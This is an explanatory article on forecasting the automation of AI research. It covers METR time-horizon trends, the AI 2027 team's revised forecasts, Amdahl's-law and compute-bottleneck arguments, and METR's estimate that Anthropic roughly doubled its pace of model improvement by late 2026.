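METR sorted its tasks by how "messy" they were, meaning how much they resembled real work with unclear feedback. On tasks of under an hour, the best model's success rate on the messy ones was about 15 months behind the rate on the tidy ones. On longer tasks the lag was seven months. Lifland admitted that fast progress on easily scored benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, but that this progress had affected real work less than he would have expected.

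### Time horizons

Lifland and Jurkovic also tried a simpler method, which extends the trend in METR's time horizons until they are long enough for a superhuman coder. METR usually calculates time horizons for a 50% success rate but also publishes them for 80%. As of early 2025, the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months since 2024.

Extrapolating the trend to a superhuman coder is difficult because forecasters disagree about the time horizon it would need. Lifland estimated about ten years of human work on tasks like METR's, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's central estimate was six weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Reaching six weeks of work (250 hours) from there would take ten doublings, and reaching ten years (20,000 hours) would take more than sixteen. At one doubling every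 4.5 months, the two targets are over two years apart.

The measured time horizon also depends heavily on the chosen success rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first put the model's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for a 50% success rate, and at 27 minutes for 80%. Someone who leaves an agent in charge of 64 GPUs overnight would want a success rate well above 50%. METR also thought the upper end of its range for Opus 4.5, over 20 hours, was probably noise caused by having too few long tasks, and it still considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The trend has therefore been reliably measured only up to about two working days, while the forecast needs it to continue to weeks or years.

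### How the forecasts fared until August 2026

In April 2025, Lifland used the benchmarks-and-gaps method to forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder, with a median date of December 2028. A month later he revised the model, and the median moved to March 2030. The largest single change, which added eight months, was a better treatment of diminishing returns, where each further improvement takes more research effort than the last.

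In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had meanwhile brought forward his forecast for an "automated coder", a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

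The RE-Bench step itself is hard to grade because METR's recent results are time horizons rather than scores on the five tasks. The forecasters have also changed their method and now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons, including that there may be no finite horizon that corresponds to an automated coder.

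Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2x in August 2026, with a doubling time of five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to 20x. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. He also named 1.04x as roughly a lower bound for current uplift, and the same calculation from there gives 2030. The forecast date therefore depends on how much AI helps engineers today, and the main evidence for that is surveys of engineers.

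Lifland later thought his overall median of 2030 had held up better than the date the original model gave him, December 2028. He had added the extra time to account for unknown problems with the model.

### New concepts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to an early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument in an online discussion. He argued that RE-Bench tasks reward making a known kind of program work better, while AI research also advances through new concepts, such as the idea of training a language model on raw text. Agents might get very good at the first kind of work and remain poor at the second. If they needed a new concept to become good at finding new concepts, faster engineering wouldn't help them do so. He offered this as a possibility rather than a prediction and used belief propagation as his example.

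Lifland replied that his argument doesn't depend on new concepts being unnecessary. He treats research as having an overall speed, which automated engineers would multiply. He expected that making experiments easier to run would lead to more new concepts per year, because people could try more odd ideas. But he conceded that the method would be of little use to forecasters if substantial automation required another breakthrough on the scale of language models and benchmark trends couldn't be used to predict when it would come.

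Kokotajlo was willing to count new concepts as one of the gaps, but considered it one of the weaker ones. He doubted that the distinction would survive further progress, because experts had so often been wrong about what language models could never do. He also asked why closing this gap should take years once algorithmic progress reached five times its usual speed.

Byrnes disputes the assumption behind that last question, that automating engineering would speed up all research. New concepts that would take ten years at the ordinary pace would arrive in two if automated engineers sped up all research fivefold, but would still take close to ten if the engineers sped up only engineering. Another participant compared this to earlier automation, which has made clocks far cheaper but has done little to lower the price of haircuts.

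Other participants thought Byrnes overrated the role of new concepts. One observed that the main parts of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, had all appeared in earlier game-playing programs, and that its developers' achievement was combining them. Another expected agents to find plenty of useful ideas by testing forgotten ones on modern hardware. Later evidence fits both views. On TasteVal, the newest models needed less compute than the experts without inventing anything new.

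### If only part of the work gets faster

The dispute over concepts is partly about how much of AI research a fast engineer can speed up. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by

speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law. The first term in the brackets is the time taken by the work that hasn't been sped up, and the second is the time taken by the work that has.

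| Share of the work that speeds up | 2x faster | 10x faster | 52x faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05x | 1.10x | 1.11x | 1.11x |
| 50% | 1.33x | 1.82x | 1.96x | 2x |
| 80% | 1.67x | 3.57x | 4.64x | 5x |
| 95% | 1.90x | 6.90x | 14.6x | 20x |

Claude Mythos Preview made training code run 52 times as fast in Anthropic's exercise. If agents sped up work that takes 10% of researchers' time by the same factor, research as a whole would speed up by only 11%, about the same as if that work took no time at all.

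Suppose the study of near-copied web pages takes 80 hours: 24 for writing and fixing code, 40 for the training runs, and 16 for designing the study and interpreting the results. If agents do the coding ten times as fast, the study takes 58.4 hours, a speedup of 1.37. If they also do the design and interpretation ten times as fast, it takes 44 hours, a speedup of 1.82. However fast the agents get at these parts, the study can't take less than the 40 hours of training.

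An agent with good research taste could reduce the training time itself. If it found a design that needed six runs instead of twelve, all six would fit on the 64 GPUs at once and finish in 20 hours. With four hours for everything else, the study would take 24 hours, 3.3 times as fast as at the start. Once coding is fast, halving the number of runs saves more time than any further gain in coding speed.

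The formula describes one project whose steps happen in sequence, but a researcher can work on a second study while the first study's model trains. People also change what they do when a task becomes easier, so s doesn't stay fixed. For example, researchers whose agents write code in minutes may run comparisons they would previously have skipped.

### When compute is the limit

The limit still applies when the group runs several studies at once, because the studies share the same machines. The group's 64 H100s provide 10,752 H100-hours a week, enough for 5.6 studies of 1,920 H100-hours each. If the group used to complete two studies a week, faster engineers can raise its output at most 2.8-fold.

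Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for this. For example, they thought an agent that makes researchers 50% more productive might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%, because the researchers would still have to wait for compute.

AI capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster researchers must work for capabilities to improve twice as fast, using a formula economists often apply when each input can partly replace the other. If each input normally contributes half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Cotra gives a range of two to three, partly because AI may not account for the entire speedup.

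She then assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for experiments matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so one estimate is that about ten times the labour is needed. This is like having researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate.

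The estimated speedup depends heavily on the assumptions. In Lifland and Jurkovic's example, labour has an exponent of about one third instead of one half, so 1.5 times the labour makes algorithmic progress 1.14 times as fast, and tripling the pace would take 27 times the labour. Formulas of this kind put no upper limit on the speedup. Under Cotra's version, which uses an exponent of one half, a hundredfold increase in labour makes algorithmic progress ten times as fast, whereas Amdahl's law allows at most a doubling if compute takes half the time. Which is closer to the truth depends on how well clever researchers can manage with fewer or smaller experiments, which is where an agent's research taste would matter most.

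### Large tasks that are easy to check

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research examined which parts of the work agents can speed up most. He estimated that, as of March 2026, publicly available models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software engineering (SWE) tasks that a program can check quickly and cheaply and that don't require new ideas. That is about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected it to be four times. He thought their horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies was a half to a third of that on METR's tasks, so it may be 40 to 60 times as long on the easily checked tasks as on typical company work.

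When a task's results are easy to check, developers can train models on it, and an agent doing the task can write its own tests and keep improving its program until it passes them. A bad decision does little damage because the next round of tests usually exposes it. Greenblatt had agents build two very large pieces of software and judged that they did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on them. He spent an hour or two writing instructions and still had to remind the agents to keep going.

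This result made him nearly double his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. But he also gives the main reason to doubt that it speeds up research much by itself. Most AI research isn't of this kind, because checking the result usually takes expensive experiments, or somebody needs taste to come up with the idea, design the test or interpret the result. The exceptions include writing a fast version of a precisely specified architecture, building internal tools, and improving prompts and scaffolds against a benchmark that is cheap to run.

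In one test, agents tried to improve something that people had already optimised well, a hard AI research task with results that were easy to check. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, spent most of their time on small adjustments, and often waited for many runs to finish.

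Greenblatt still expects fairly large speedups even without good taste, because he believes much current progress comes from unremarkable research. A very fast engineer with mediocre taste could do a lot of this research if people supplied the ideas. But in March he thought that, at the rate models were improving, an agent that used expensive compute more efficiently than the best experts was at least several years away. TasteVal has since found a model doing this on small problems that a program can score, which suggests he was too pessimistic about at least that kind of taste.

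### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

Anthropic defines a threshold for AI's overall effect on progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Under the July 2026 version, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if the cause is plausibly the automation of research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, so it didn't consider the threshold met yet.

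METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed days later and found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3x or as high as 3x. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR also judged that Anthropic's August public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

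The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for other ways of analysing the data, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

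If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, Cotra's simple formula implies that researchers' labour has become about 2.7 times as productive at a pace of 1.4x, about 6 times at 1.9x and about 18 times at 3x. These figures don't account for improvements becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff reported 12x, which is within this range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any answer they could have given.

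Three things make the doubling less certain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and according to Infobae, METR warns that it may overstate the real improvement. If developers use agents to select for the skills being measured, the index would speed up more than anything else would. METR also thinks that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Anthropic's test sets a harder standard by using the fastest sustained earlier rate.

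Much of the evidence comes from models that only Anthropic can run. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) He thinks that explanation fails when the internal models are included. The estimate in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7x, and METR says its own estimate is higher because it had data on newer unreleased models.

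Even so, an acceleration well short of doubling would be a large effect for systems that work mostly as assistants. It would show that a company can speed up its research considerably without letting agents decide how to use its compute. Such an acceleration wouldn't settle Byrnes's objection, since the index could rise faster through incremental work alone. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised the company's own analysis, including where it stands against its threshold.

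### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report led the AI 2027 team to change its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the report that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold. (If the pace of progress rises from 1 to 1.9 and AI causes 80% of the rise, AI alone brings the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7.) By this measure, progress is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although in August the same team used a broader set of measures and found progress running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

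The new forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", a system with which a company would do better using AI researchers alone than using the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

They estimate this date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 when restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate, but a later date when those simulations must also have AI speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May.

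The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks, because several of them rely on the same few reports from inside Anthropic. Before the METR report, even the most aggressive version of the team's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7x or more by November. The team takes this as a sign that the model was wrong. But the range around METR's estimate is wide, so some of the surprise could also come from the estimate being too high.

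The forecast also depends on agents not soon running short of compute, data or good ideas. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it has no confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the details. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, because small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a great deal.
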